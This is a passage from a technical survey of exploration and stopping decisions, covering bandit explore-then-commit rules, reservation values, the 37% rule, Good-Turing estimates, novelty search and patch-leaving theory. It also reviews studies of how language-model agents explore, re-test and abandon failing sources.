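$$\Delta\big[\,n + (T-2n)\,P(\text{wrong choice})\,\big].$$

More exploration means more rounds spent on the worse option but a lower chance of choosing it for good. For normally distributed rewards with standard deviation 1, Garivier and colleagues balance the two by setting

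$$n = \frac{2w}{\Delta^2}, \qquad \text{where } w\,e^{w} = \frac{T^2\Delta^4}{32\pi},$$

and rounding $n$ up to a whole number. Since $w$ grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the horizon, the agent should explore more when the horizon is longer, but a smaller share of the time. These are the results for a gap of 0.2:

| Horizon (rounds) | Tries of each option | Share of rounds spent exploring |
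|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 103 | 21% |
| 10,000 | 283 | 6% |
| 100,000 | 486 | 1% |

The formula requires the gap, which the agent usually doesn't know before it explores. Suppose the horizon is 10,000 rounds and the agent assumes a gap of 0.2 when the real gap is 0.1. It tries each option 283 times when it should try each 677 times. It commits to the worse option about 12% of the time instead of 3%, and its expected regret is 139 instead of 96.

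An agent that doesn't know the gap between two options' average rewards can use the rewards it observes to decide when to stop exploring. Under one rule from Garivier and colleagues, it stops once the difference between the observed averages exceeds $\sqrt{4\ln(T/2n)/n}$, where $T$ is the total number of rounds and $n$ is the number of times it has tried each option. When $T$ is 10,000, this threshold is 0.40 after 100 tries of each option and 0.08 after 1,000. The agent therefore stops exploring sooner when the gap is large.

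Garivier and colleagues then asked whether an agent should separate exploring from committing at all. They compared explore-then-commit with methods that never commit to one option, such as the upper confidence bound (UCB) method. UCB gives each option an optimistic score, its average reward so far plus a bonus that shrinks as the agent tries that option more often, and always picks the option with the highest score. The numbers below are the lowest regret each approach can achieve over very long horizons, in multiples of $\ln(T)/\Delta$.

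| Approach | Gap known | Gap unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Try each option a fixed number of times, then commit | 4 | no fixed number works |
| Explore until the evidence is strong enough, then commit | 1 | 4 |
| Never finally commit | 1/2 | 2 |

Separating the phases therefore doubles the regret, even with the best possible stopping rule. An agent that has committed can't go back if the option performs poorly, so it has to be surer before it commits. It also tries both options equally often while exploring, even when one already looks worse. The proof assumes this equal sampling. Without that assumption, as *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) notes, UCB would count as an explore-then-commit method whose exploration never ends.

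The doubling matters less than it sounds for many agents. It applies to long horizons, and in simulations with a gap of 0.2, an explore-then-commit method did very well on short ones and started to fall behind only when the horizon was much longer than 250 rounds. The penalty can also be smaller when there are more options. If nine options tie for second place, long-run regret is at most a third higher. An agent can avoid the penalty and still commit eventually. The algorithm in *Double Explore-then-Commit* (2020) makes a provisional choice, uses it for a while, tests the rejected options once more and only then commits for good.

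### Language models choosing between two peers

Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, gave language models a two-armed bandit framed as a delegation task. In each of 50 rounds, an agent passed an arithmetic question to one of two peers. Peer A answered correctly 60% of the time and peer B 50%. Before each choice, the agent saw how many questions each peer had received and how many it had answered correctly. The prompt also included a note that a peer with few attempts might be underexplored.

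Three older language models (Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5) and UCB each went through 30 runs. UCB mostly chose A but kept trying B occasionally. The language models typically settled on one peer, in many runs B, within the first few rounds and gave it nearly all the questions.

Some of these mistakes were unavoidable. Even an agent that gave each peer 25 questions would rank them wrongly about a quarter of the time, because a gap of ten percentage points is small compared with the noise. An agent that used the worse peer for the whole run would also get only five fewer correct answers on average. Qwen's behavior with larger gaps is stronger evidence of a problem, because it often gave nearly all the questions to A even when A was right only 10% of the time and B 50%. GPT-5 explored somewhat more than the other two models, but it still divided its questions much less evenly than UCB did.

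Choi and colleagues also tested what kind of help Qwen needed, using peers that were right 60% and 40% of the time. With the ordinary prompt, 50% of runs ended with Qwen choosing the worse peer in most of the last ten rounds. Putting the UCB formula in the prompt reduced this to 23%, and supplying UCB scores from a calculator reduced it to zero. So the model could act on the scores but couldn't reliably calculate them.

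The problem also appeared in a more realistic task. Ten copies of Qwen each had a different passage, and only some of the passages helped answer a question. The agents did worse when they chose whom to consult than when they consulted peers at random.

### Splitting 60 measurements between new candidates and re-tests

Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, gave agents a fixed budget of measurements to divide between exploring and confirming, and found errors in both directions. Their simulated laboratory has 160,000 candidates, each a string of four letters with a hidden true value. The agent gets 60 measurements, in 15 rounds of four, and can use each one to test a new candidate or remeasure an old one. Readings have a random error of about 7%. After the last round, the agent names one candidate and is scored on that candidate's true value. This is close to best-arm identification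 with a fixed budget, except that the agent must also work out which candidates are worth trying.

The researchers used one computer-generated set of values and two from real protein experiments, with the names scrambled so that models couldn't answer from memory. For comparison, they wrote simple scripts. The "guessing rule" mostly tries small changes to its best candidate and does a fixed number of re-tests each round. The "model-guided rule" uses its readings to estimate how much each letter contributes, then tests the most promising new candidates and re-tests its best ones so far. The table shows results for the generated values and for one of the proteins, GB1. The best possible pick is worth 8.76 in both.

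| Agent | Re-tests, generated | Final pick, generated | Re-tests, GB1 | Final pick, GB1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 |
| Guessing rule | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 |
| Model-guided rule | 38% | 7.93 | 23% | 5.61 |

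On the generated values, the two scripts spend 24% and 38% of their measurements on re-tests. Compared with that range, three models re-tested far too much, Gemini 3.1 Pro too little, and GPT-6.1 Sol slightly too much. All five made a worse final pick than the guessing rule, but the differences were small. On GB1 they were much larger. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 measured an average of only 3.9 and 2.4 different candidates in a whole campaign, and their picks were very poor. (GPT-6.1 Sol's lead over the guessing rule there could be due to chance.)

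The generated values need more re-testing than GB1 because their top candidates are closer together. The ten best generated candidates all lie within a third of a noise standard deviation of each other, so a single reading often misorders them. On GB1, the ten best are spread over about three noise standard deviations, and one reading is usually enough. By that standard, every model, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, re-tested too much on GB1.

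Difficulty proposing new candidates seems to explain much of the re-testing by the three heavy re-testers. Even when Karim and Keon made every reading exact, which left no noise to check, these models spent between half and nearly all of their measurements on candidates they had already ordered. Giving them a running summary of their readings changed the share of re-tests by less than five percentage points, while a list of ten promising untried candidates reduced it by 18 to 31 points on the generated values. On GB1, the same kind of list raised the final picks of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 by more than three units.

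Gemini 3.1 Pro had the opposite problem. On the generated values, it found candidates about as good as the guessing rule's but often chose the wrong one at the end. In 78% of campaigns, it based its final pick on a single reading, compared with 2% for the guessing rule. When Karim and Keon replayed its campaigns and used the last round to re-test its three leading candidates, they recovered only about a quarter of the value lost by choosing wrongly. By then it had dozens of candidates with one reading each, and four measurements were too few to tell which was best.

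Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 ran with reasoning turned off. Turning it on for Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash lowered their re-testing only to 69% and 82%, so the lack of reasoning explains at most part of these two models' behavior.

### Knowing the rule and acting greedily

An agent may explore badly because it doesn't know a good strategy, or because it knows one and doesn't follow it. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these explanations using three sizes of Gemma 2, a family of small open models from 2024. The models played bandit games with 10 or 20 buttons and 50 presses. With 10 buttons, the two larger models tried 65% of them on average, and the smallest tried 40%. When the models had to answer without reasoning first, they tried only 25%. After the first 10 presses, they hardly tried any new buttons and kept pressing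 the best one they had found.

In a further experiment, Schmied and colleagues asked the largest model to write out the UCB method, calculate the scores and act on them. It identified the correct button in 87% of its calculations. When it did, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the button with the highest score among those it had already tried. They call this a knowing-doing gap.

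Acting greedily isn't always a mistake, however. With 20 buttons and only 50 presses, the two larger models had lower regret than UCB, because UCB uses many presses to explore and has too few left to benefit from what it learns. With 10 buttons, more exploration would have helped. The largest model came close to UCB when it was made to try every button once at the start, so it could choose well once it had the information. Training the smallest model by reinforcement learning raised the share of buttons it tried by 12 percentage points. Adding a reward for trying new buttons during training helped more.

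Making a model's output more random is a poor substitute for setting a confidence threshold. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) reports that raising the temperature, which controls this randomness, changes how the model's behavior looks but not its underlying strategy.

Newer models don't always explore too little. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) had three models choose among three named options. When the names were meaningless strings, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did about as well as UCB. This test was easy because the rewards had no noise, so trying each option once was enough to find the best. But when the worst option was named "Highest" and the best "Lowest", Qwen3-32B lost about 79% of the reward it could have lost, compared with 16% for meaningless names. Gemini was much less affected, at 27%. An agent that trusts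 an option's name may not test the alternatives.

The gap between knowing and doing also shows up in newer models on longer tasks. In *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 managed an importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks while hidden problems, such as port congestion or a failing supplier, came and went. The models identified 84 to 88% of the problems, usually within a week, yet two of them ended with higher costs than a simple ordering rule that ignores all warning signs. Those two ran out of stock least often in the weeks when they had correctly identified a problem, which suggests that they spent too much on protection. A model that fails to act well on what it knows may therefore be overreacting rather than doing too little.

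The closest recent follow-up to the Gemma experiments, *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026), points to a different cause. It tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on seven problems such as improving a protein or a chemical reaction. It is not a direct replication, because the models chose batches of experiments from hundreds or thousands of possibilities. The models mentioned exploration in 92% of their reasoning records, but mostly picked candidates similar to those they had already seen. How strongly a model expressed an intention to explore did not correlate with how novel its choices were.

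Akke and colleagues argue that these models attempt to explore but can't identify which candidates would be informative. Telling them to explore changed nothing, while a statistical tool that estimated each candidate's uncertainty helped partly. The largest change came from also removing the list of past results from the prompt, so that the model could use them only through the tool. The model then explored about as much as a standard statistical method. This supports the view that past results in the prompt kept the models' choices close to what they had already seen. However, the extra exploration didn't measurably improve the results across the seven problems, and it may help only where the best candidates are far from the known ones.

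## Searching when the options are not yet known

A bandit agent starts with a list of options and only has to learn how good each one is. Someone looking for a flat has no such list, and neither does an agent looking for ways to speed up a program. Finding each option takes time or money, so the agent has to compare the best option it has found with options it has never seen.

### The reservation value

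The comparison is easiest when the agent knows what the unseen options are like on the whole. Suppose each look costs $c$ and reveals an option of value $X$, drawn at random from a distribution the agent knows. If the best option so far is worth $s$, another look gains $X - s$ when the new option is better and nothing when it is worse. The reservation value is the $s$ at which the average gain equals the cost:

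$$c = \mathbb{E}[\max(X - s,\, 0)].$$

An agent with less than this in hand should keep looking, and an agent with more should stop.

Suppose the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A new option beats $s$ with probability $1 - s$, and when it does, it is better by $(1-s)/2$ on average. The equation becomes $c = (1-s)^2/2$, which gives $s = 1 - \sqrt{2c}$. The agent should hold out for at least 0.8 if a look costs 0.02, and at least 0.6 if a look costs 0.08.

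At a cost of 0.02 per look, one option in five is good enough. On average, the agent therefore looks at five options, at a total cost of 0.10, and ends up with one worth 0.90. The net gain is 0.80, which equals the reservation value. McMillan and Rothschild (1994) show in *Search* that the two always match when the search can go on indefinitely under the same conditions, because an agent should turn down exactly those options that are worth less than starting again.

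The equation accounts for only the next look. This gives the exact answer here because the agent learns nothing from one look about what later looks will find, so if another look isn't worthwhile now, it won't be after the next one either. The same approach was a mistake for the crashing program, where opening one settings file was useless without opening the other. A wider spread of values raises the reservation value even if the average stays the same, because the agent can take an unusually good option and ignore the bad ones.

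Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) extended the rule to options that differ in their costs and prospects. Each option is a closed box. The agent calculates each box's reservation value from that box alone and opens the box with the highest one. It stops when the best value it has found exceeds the reservation value of every box still closed.

The best option to explore first may not be the one worth most on its own. In Weitzman's example, a research department considers two ways of making a product and will use at most one. Alpha costs 15 to develop, takes one period, and saves either 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and has a 20% chance of saving 240 and an 80% chance of saving nothing. At an interest rate of 10% per period, developing only alpha is worth 55.5 and developing only omega is worth 19.7. Yet the department should start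 with omega because its reservation value is higher, at about 58 compared with about 56 for alpha. Starting with omega is worth 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha.

That advantage is tiny, but the reason for it applies widely. The department can still try alpha if omega fails, and it avoids paying for alpha if omega succeeds. Bad outcomes therefore matter little when an agent decides what to try first, provided it can try something else afterward. A tight budget makes safer options more attractive, so the department should choose alpha if it could afford only one project.

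The rule also requires the boxes to be independent and the agent to know what each might contain. A coding agent's options are not independent when one failed fix changes its estimate of whether the others will work. Weitzman thought something like the rule should still apply in more realistic problems, but warned that it does not readily generalize.

### Where the 37% rule comes from

The most famous stopping rule gives a different answer for an employer who interviews a known number of applicants in random order and must accept or reject each one on the spot. The employer knows only how the applicants seen so far rank against one another, and succeeds only by hiring the best of all the applicants. The optimal strategy is to reject roughly the first 37% and then hire the first applicant who is better than everyone before.

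To see why, suppose the employer rejects a fraction $x$ of the applicants, and the best one comes later, at position $t$ (also measured as a fraction). The employer reaches that applicant only if nobody in between triggered an earlier hire. This happens when the best of the applicants before $t$ was among those rejected at the start, which has probability $x/t$. Averaging over the possible positions gives a chance of success of

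$$\int_x^1 \frac{x}{t}\,dt = -x\ln x.$$

This is largest when $x = 1/e$, or about 37%, and the chance of success there is also about 37%.

This answer depends on three assumptions. If the employer could return to rejected applicants, and interviews were free, the best plan would be to see everyone and then choose. If the employer saw scores from a known distribution instead of ranks, it could recognize an outstanding early applicant, and the best strategy would succeed about 58% of the time. If the employer wanted a high value on average, rather than only the very best applicant, it would do better to reject fewer applicants at the start. With 100 applicants whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, rejecting the first 37 yields an average of 0.80, while rejecting only the first 9 yields 0.905.

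The puzzle also assumes that looking is free. With 100 applicants, an employer who follows the 37% rule interviews about 74 of them on average. At 0.02 per interview, that would cost 1.48, more than the best possible applicant is worth. By contrast, the agent with a reservation value of 0.8 stopped after five looks on average.

An agent booking a hotel can usually go back to an earlier listing, can see prices and ratings, and loses little by taking the second-best room, so it has no reason to spend the first 37% of its search just looking. The 37% rule fits better when offers expire, as they do for someone selling a house.

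### Learning what is out there

One advantage of the 37% rule is that, unlike a reservation value, it requires no knowledge of how the values are distributed. Rothschild (1974), in *Searching for the Lowest Price When the Distribution of Prices Is Unknown*, thought it absurd to suppose that shoppers have this knowledge and worked out what they should do without it.

When the distribution is unknown, each option the agent finds may improve on its best so far, and also changes what it expects from further search. Suppose an agent is trying to speed up a program and will keep only the best rewrite it tries. If earlier programmers tuned the program well, every rewrite saves 5 seconds. Otherwise, half of the rewrites save 20 seconds and half save 60. The agent considers the two cases equally likely, and trying a rewrite takes effort worth 4 saved seconds.

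If the first rewrite saves 5 seconds, the agent should stop, because every other rewrite would save the same. If the first rewrite saves 20 seconds, the agent should continue, because that saving shows that the program is poorly tuned and the next rewrite has an even chance of saving 40 seconds more, an average gain of 20 seconds. No single reservation value can describe an agent that accepts a saving of 5 seconds but turns down a saving of 20.

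Rothschild's shoppers face a fixed list of possible prices with unknown probabilities, and cannot return to a price they have refused. Their best strategy is to have a set of acceptable prices and revise it as they learn. The set usually grows, because shoppers who keep seeing high prices become discouraged and accept prices they would have refused at first. For any starting beliefs, there is a number of stores after which a shopper will accept any price.

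Whether a good find should prolong the search depends on what the agent believed beforehand. Rothschild proved that shoppers whose beliefs follow a Dirichlet distribution still use a cutoff price, though the cutoff changes during the search. For these shoppers, seeing a price raises its probability and lowers the probability of every other price by the same proportion, so a good find is no evidence that better ones exist. In the program example, a good find was strong evidence of better ones because the rewrites share a cause.

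Adam showed in *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative* (1999) that reservation values remain optimal for a large class of learning rules. But according to *Bayesian Sequential Search with Censored Observations* (2026), Baucells and Zorc proved in 2025 that a single reservation value generally fails when the values follow a bell curve whose mean and spread are both unknown. One plausible reason is that an extreme find suggests a wide spread, which makes search more valuable.

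Discovering new options can justify more search even if none of them is good. *Optimal Search and Discovery* (2019) describes a consumer who uncovers products a few at a time and learns along the way how many there are. A page of unappealing products doesn't change the value of stopping, but if the page is longer than expected, the consumer may reasonably expect more products on the next one.

### Estimating how much remains unseen

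An agent can also learn from repetition. If its search keeps turning up things it has already found, it has probably seen most of what that search can find. The Good–Turing estimate turns this into a number. After $n$ finds, of which $N_1$ are things that have appeared exactly once, the chance that the next find is new is about

$$\frac{N_1}{n}.$$

The Good-Turing estimate comes from setting aside each find in turn and checking whether it would have been new given the others, which is true only of things that appeared once. *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators* notes that the estimate has almost no bias.

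Suppose an agent feeds random inputs to a program to make it crash. After 200 crashes, it has found a dozen causes, 6 of them only once, so the next crash has about a 3% chance (6/200) of revealing a new cause. If the agent earns 50 points for a new cause and loses 1 point for each further crash it produces, the next crash would earn 1.5 points on average. That is more than the 1 point lost, so the agent should continue. If only 3 causes had appeared once, the next crash would earn 0.75 points on average, and the agent should stop.

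The estimate is much more accurate for the chance of finding something new than for the number of things left. *Statistical estimation for Large Numbers of Rare Events* tests it five times on 100 draws from 1,000 equally likely items. Each time, the true chance of drawing something new was about 90%, and the estimates ranged from 84% to 96%. But estimates of the total number of items from the same data ranged from 575 to 2,450.

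Small samples can also make the estimate too low. If every option found in 20 searches appeared more than once, the estimate is zero, yet an option that turns up in 10% of searches would have a 12% chance of being missed by all 20. The estimate's usefulness also depends on the distribution. Ohannessian and Dahleh (2010) found that it does especially well when there are many rare items, as with words in a language, but that for some other distributions a guess that ignores the data does as well.

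The most serious failure for an AI agent comes from how it searches. The estimate assumes that each find is an independent draw from the same source. If the agent avoids repeats, every find appears only once and the estimate stays at 100% no matter how long the search runs. If a language model proposes the same three fixes every time, the estimate correctly predicts that asking again in the same way will produce little new, but it gives no information about fixes the model never proposes.

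Language models seem to propose new options better when the options are meaningful. Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, found that language models help to explore large sets of meaningful options by suggesting good candidates. When Karim and Keon tested models on scrambled names, however, several ran short of new candidates and re-tested old ones.

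### Settling for good enough

An agent that satisfices, in Simon's term, sets an aspiration level and takes the first option that meets it. It doesn't need to know the distribution of options or estimate what remains. It can set a separate level for each thing it cares about, such as the price and location of a flat, without working out how much location is worth in money. An aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find.

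A reservation value is an aspiration level calculated from the costs and the distribution. An agent that can't do the calculation may still do well, because moderate errors in the level reduce its earnings only a little. If values again lie between 0 and 1 and each look costs 0.02, the best level is 0.8, which earns 0.80 after costs. Any fixed level from 0.6 to 0.9 earns at least 0.75. A level of 0.98 earns slightly less than nothing, because the agent looks at 50 options on average to find one that meets it.

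An agent can recover most of the loss by lowering its aspiration level after each rejection. If it starts at 0.98 and lowers the level by 0.05 each time, it stops after about six looks and earns 0.75. It doesn't need to know how the values are distributed, although choosing a step of 0.05 assumes some idea of their scale.

However, an agent that lowers its aspiration level after each disappointment is treating the disappointment as evidence that good options are scarce, when they may be plentiful somewhere it hasn't looked. If it has searched only a poor region, it will lower its standards until something there is acceptable.

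### When rewards point the wrong way

Rewards can keep an agent in such a region. A reward is deceptive if taking steps that increase it leads the agent away from the best outcome. The standard example is a maze with a dead end that comes close to the exit. A robot rewarded for being closer to the exit will enter the dead end and stay there, because leaving would lower its reward.

In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley tried ignoring the goal. They evolved small neural networks that steered a simulated robot through a maze. One version favored networks whose robots finished close to the exit. The other, called novelty search, favored networks whose robots finished far from where other robots had finished. The first version solved the harder of two mazes in 3 of 40 runs, and novelty search solved it in 39. Because novelty search did not reward ending up in a familiar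 dead end, it spread along the corridors until it reached the exit.

Novelty search works when the number of new places is limited. When Lehman and Stanley opened the maze's outer wall, so that robots could wander outside indefinitely, novelty search mostly failed too. It also doesn't tell an agent when to stop, and somebody still has to check whether a robot has reached the exit. Rewards that have leveled off are weak evidence that the search is finished, because they also level off in a dead end.

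Language models get stuck in a similar way, as with the trap branches that JafariRaviz and colleagues built into their tree. In another of their tasks, the models searched a hidden landscape with several peaks. They often settled early on a minor peak and used most of their remaining queries near it. These queries counted as exploration but had little chance of finding a higher peak elsewhere.

An agent rewarded for surprise may get stuck watching television static, because it can never predict the next picture. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem. One remedy is to reward learning progress, the rate at which the agent's predictions improve. The agent then moves on from static, where its predictions can't improve, and from anything it has fully understood.

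*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos et al., 2026) argues that current language-model agents do not do this. When such an agent investigates a new material, it generates varied hypotheses and tests them in no particular order. A curious agent, as the paper defines it, would predict the result of each possible experiment under each hypothesis, run the one it expects to learn most from, and use what it learned in later work. This is a position paper, not an experiment, and it leaves open whether a model might do some of this internally as it reads its own record. But the distinction is useful because only the curious agent estimates how much it would learn from the next experiment, which gives it a basis for deciding that it has learned enough.

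### Measuring exploration on hidden maps

An observer usually sees only what an agent does, not why. *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a set of simple maps that let an observer infer some mistakes from the agent's moves alone.

The agent moves around a grid one square at a time and sees only its current square and which directions are open. Some squares hold subtasks, and each subtask may require others first. For example, the agent may find the goal early but be unable to complete it until it has found and completed two other subtasks. Finding a subtask reveals the names of related ones but not where they are. The names are random codes, so the agent can't guess the order from them. The total number of moves allowed is three times the number of open squares on the map.

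The method first works out what a sensible agent could be trying to do at each step:

- If no subtask is ready to complete, the agent has to explore, so its useful destinations are the unvisited squares it knows it can reach.
- If the goal itself is ready, or the agent has visited the whole map, it has to use what it knows and go to a square where something is ready.
- If another subtask is ready and unvisited squares remain, either kind of destination is acceptable.

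A move that brings the agent no closer to any useful destination counts as an exploration error in the first situation, an exploitation error in the second, and both in the third.

This test alone would miss an agent that wanders back and forth between several possible destinations, since nearly every move brings it closer to one of them. Park and colleagues therefore also track repetition since the agent last made progress, either by completing a subtask or by entering a new square. They compute

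$$S = c + e + n,$$

where $c$ is the number of loops in the agent's path, $e$ counts crossings of the same connection beyond the second, and $n$ counts visits to the same square beyond the second. When several destinations are possible, a move that increases $S$ is an error. An agent that steps up from a square, back, down and back again commits its first error on the fourth move, when it stands on the same square for the third time. The allowance of two matches a classical result that an agent can explore an unknown network by crossing each connection at most twice.

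The method penalizes neither cautious nor bold strategies, because it doesn't compare the agent's route with an ideal one. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both completed every map, but in the second half of their runs Gemini kept visiting new squares while Opus tended to head straight for known targets. For the same reason, the method catches only clear mistakes and counts no error when an agent makes a long but orderly detour.

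Across 13 models, a straight line fitted to the logarithm of the exploration error accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success rates ($R^2 = 0.947$), while the exploitation error accounted for only 0.6% ($R^2 = 0.006$).

Much of this contrast comes from the design of the task. An agent can't complete a subtask it hasn't found, so poor exploration leads to failure almost by definition. An agent that finds little also has few chances to misuse what it knows, so it can fail with a low exploitation error. An agent that has found everything only has to walk back to known squares, and the move limit is generous enough to allow many wasted moves. Failed runs also last until the moves run out, which leaves more time for an agent to go around in circles. The result could easily be reversed in a task where everything is visible from the start but many steps are difficult to carry out. The study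 does show that the models differed widely in how well they searched, and that those differences mattered on these maps.

### A prompt and a written memory

Park and colleagues tested whether changing one sentence in the instructions would alter how GPT-4.1, an older model, searched. Without advice, it succeeded in 63% of games. Telling it to prioritize unvisited squares raised this to 80%, telling it to complete known subtasks first lowered it to 50%, and telling it to balance the two gave 72%. With 54 games per prompt, the difference between 80% and 50% is clear, but chance could explain part of the rise from 63% to 80%. The best sentence also depends on the task. The designers built these maps to reward exploration, and a user who doesn't know whether their own task rewards it won't know which sentence to add.

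A written memory helped more. A small program recorded what the agent had seen and added a summary to each turn. The summary listed the squares the agent had visited, those it could reach but hadn't visited, and the subtasks ready to complete. All of this was already in the agent's record of the game.

| Model | Success | Exploration error | Moves in successful games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 0.297 | 92.5 |
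| GPT-4.1 with memory | 93% | 0.053 | 66.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 52% | 0.172 | 94.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite with memory | 89% | 0.030 | 68.0 |

Most of the apparent failure to explore therefore came from the models losing track of where they had already looked. They needed a reliable list of unexplored places more than they needed encouragement to explore.

Giving the subtasks meaningful names had mixed effects. When they were named after steps in cooking pasta, GPT-4.1 succeeded in 9 of 20 games instead of 3. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite succeeded in 5 either way, and its exploration error rose from 0.181 to 0.241. Knowing that a sauce goes with pasta helps an agent plan, but the agent still has to search the map for the sauce.

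### How training on tasks narrows the search

A model's training can also change how widely it explores. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured this by putting models in three simulated environments (a household, a science laboratory and a crafting game) with no task, and telling them to find out as much as they could in up to 100 steps. Each environment had a list of facts to discover, such as locations, important objects and actions that work. Coverage is the share of that list the agent found.

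The small open model Qwen3-4B covered 28.5% on average. After reinforcement learning that rewarded it for completing tasks in these environments, it covered 18.8%.

| Environment | Coverage before training | Coverage after training |
|---|---|---|
| Household | 35.5% | 32.8% |
| Science laboratory | 29.3% | 12.9% |
| Crafting game | 20.6% | 10.8% |

In the laboratory, the trained model stopped after 43 steps on average, down from 88 before training. In the household, it took more steps, up from 19 to 36, but discovered slightly less.

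The same training raised Qwen3-4B's success rate on tasks from 23% to 74%. Some of the lost coverage may be harmless, because a model that has practiced in an environment has less need to explore it, and nobody had trained this one to act without a task. But the narrower habits caused problems when conditions changed. After Ye and colleagues moved objects in the household and altered which actions were possible, the model trained only on tasks lost much of its advantage. In its failed runs, 63% of its actions were repeats, often of actions that had just failed.

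Ye and colleagues got better results by replacing some of the task practice with practice at exploring. They trained Qwen3-4B with one exploration run, rewarded for coverage, for every five task runs. The trained model succeeded on 77% of tasks when it started work at once and on 79.5% when it could explore first. Exploring first made practically no difference for the model trained only on tasks.

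How much exploration helps an agent depends on the information it gathers. Ye and colleagues let various models explore and gave their notes to the original Qwen3-4B before it attempted the tasks. Notes from Claude Opus 4.5, which covered 89.5% of the facts, raised Qwen3-4B's success rate by 8.6 percentage points. Qwen3-4B's own notes lowered its success rate by 2.2 points, so it would have done better to start the tasks without exploring.

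## Leaving a source that has stopped helping

An agent can search sensibly and still learn nothing if its source has failed. A search index may be out of date, or a retrieval system may have started returning pages on the wrong topic. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) points out that a search tool cannot detect its own failure. The agent still gets text, with no warning that anything is wrong, so it has to recognize the failure from the results.

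One useless result is weak evidence that a source has failed, because working sources return useless results too. Suppose the agent is initially 90% sure that a source works. Suppose also that a working source returns a useless result 40% of the time and a failed source always does. Each useless result then multiplies the odds that the source works by 0.4.

| Useless results in a row | Probability that the source works | Chance that the next result is useful |
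|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 54% |
| 1 | 0.78 | 47% |
| 2 | 0.59 | 35% |
| 3 | 0.37 | 22% |
| 4 | 0.19 | 11% |
| 5 | 0.08 | 5% |

If answering with a useful result scores 1 point more than answering without one, and each query subtracts 0.1 points, the agent should query the source again after four useless results and leave it after five.

This is Wald's test, except that a single useful result proves that the source works. The agent should therefore count only the useless results since the last useful one, because the source may have failed after that.

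The calculation also assumes that the results are independent. Nearly identical queries tend to fail for the same reason, so five failures are little stronger evidence than one.

### Sources that may recover

Some failures are temporary, which makes waiting more worthwhile. Suppose a failed source has a 20% chance of recovering before each new query and keeps working once it recovers. After five useless results, the next query has a 43% chance of reaching a working source, compared with 8% without recovery. That chance never drops below a third, however many useless results follow, and the chance of a useful result levels off at 20%, so at 0.1 points per query the agent should never leave.

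With a 5% chance of recovery, the agent should leave after six useless results, only one more than if recovery were impossible. The number of useless results it should accept before leaving depends heavily on how often sources recover, which the agent usually has to guess. If recovery depends on time rather than the number of queries, the agent can also do something else and come back later.

### The marginal value theorem

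Whether to leave also depends on what else is available. Biologists study this in animals that feed in patches, such as a bird that flies from one berry bush to the next. Eric Charnov's marginal value theorem, published in 1976, shows that the bird should leave a bush when its rate of gain there falls to its average rate across the whole habitat, including the time it spends flying.

If the bird gathers $g(t)$ berries in $t$ minutes and needs $\tau$ minutes to reach the next bush, its average rate is $g(t)/(t+\tau)$. That rate is highest at the time $t^*$ where

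$$g'(t^*) = \frac{g(t^*)}{t^* + \tau}.$$

Suppose $g(t) = 12t/(t+4)$, so the berries get harder to find. With bushes 4 minutes apart, the bird should stay for 4 minutes and gather 6 berries. It then averages 0.75 berries a minute, which is also the bush's yield when the bird leaves. With bushes 9 minutes apart, it should stay for 6 minutes and leave when the yield has dropped to 0.48. By the same logic, an agent with a good second search tool should leave a poor one early, while an agent whose only alternative is to guess should stay longer.

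Charnov's bird has an easier problem than the agent. Stephens (1988) explains in *Foraging Theory Up, Down, and Sideways* that the forager in this model knows all the relevant quantities, recognizes each type of patch on arrival and learns nothing while feeding. It therefore never has to work out whether a bush is empty or it has just been unlucky. *Efficient planning and implementation of optimal foraging strategies under energetic constraints* states that the theorem also assumes the forager will reliably find another patch.

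Biologists have extended the theorem to foragers that are uncertain about their environment. Webb, Steffan and colleagues (2024), in *Foraging Under Uncertainty Follows the Marginal Value Theorem*, combine it with Bayesian updating of the forager's beliefs. *Uncertainty drives deviations in normative foraging decision strategies* treats leaving a patch as a decision the forager makes once its evidence reaches a threshold, much like the calculation for the failing source. Real birds can behave similarly. Birds hunting for prey in groups of pine cones left each group after a roughly constant time without a catch, and gave up sooner in environments where they caught more overall.

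### An experiment with sources that fail on schedule

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, tested whether language-model agents leave a failing source for the right reason. Each question required two facts, and came with its own small knowledge base of ten paragraphs, two of which contained those facts. The agent could search, look up a keyword or give its final answer, and had eight actions in total. To simulate a failure, the researchers replaced a result with a paragraph from another question's knowledge base. They used six patterns:

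- The source always works.
- The source always fails.
- The source fails for the first one, two or three results and then recovers (three separate patterns).
- The source works for two results and then fails for good.

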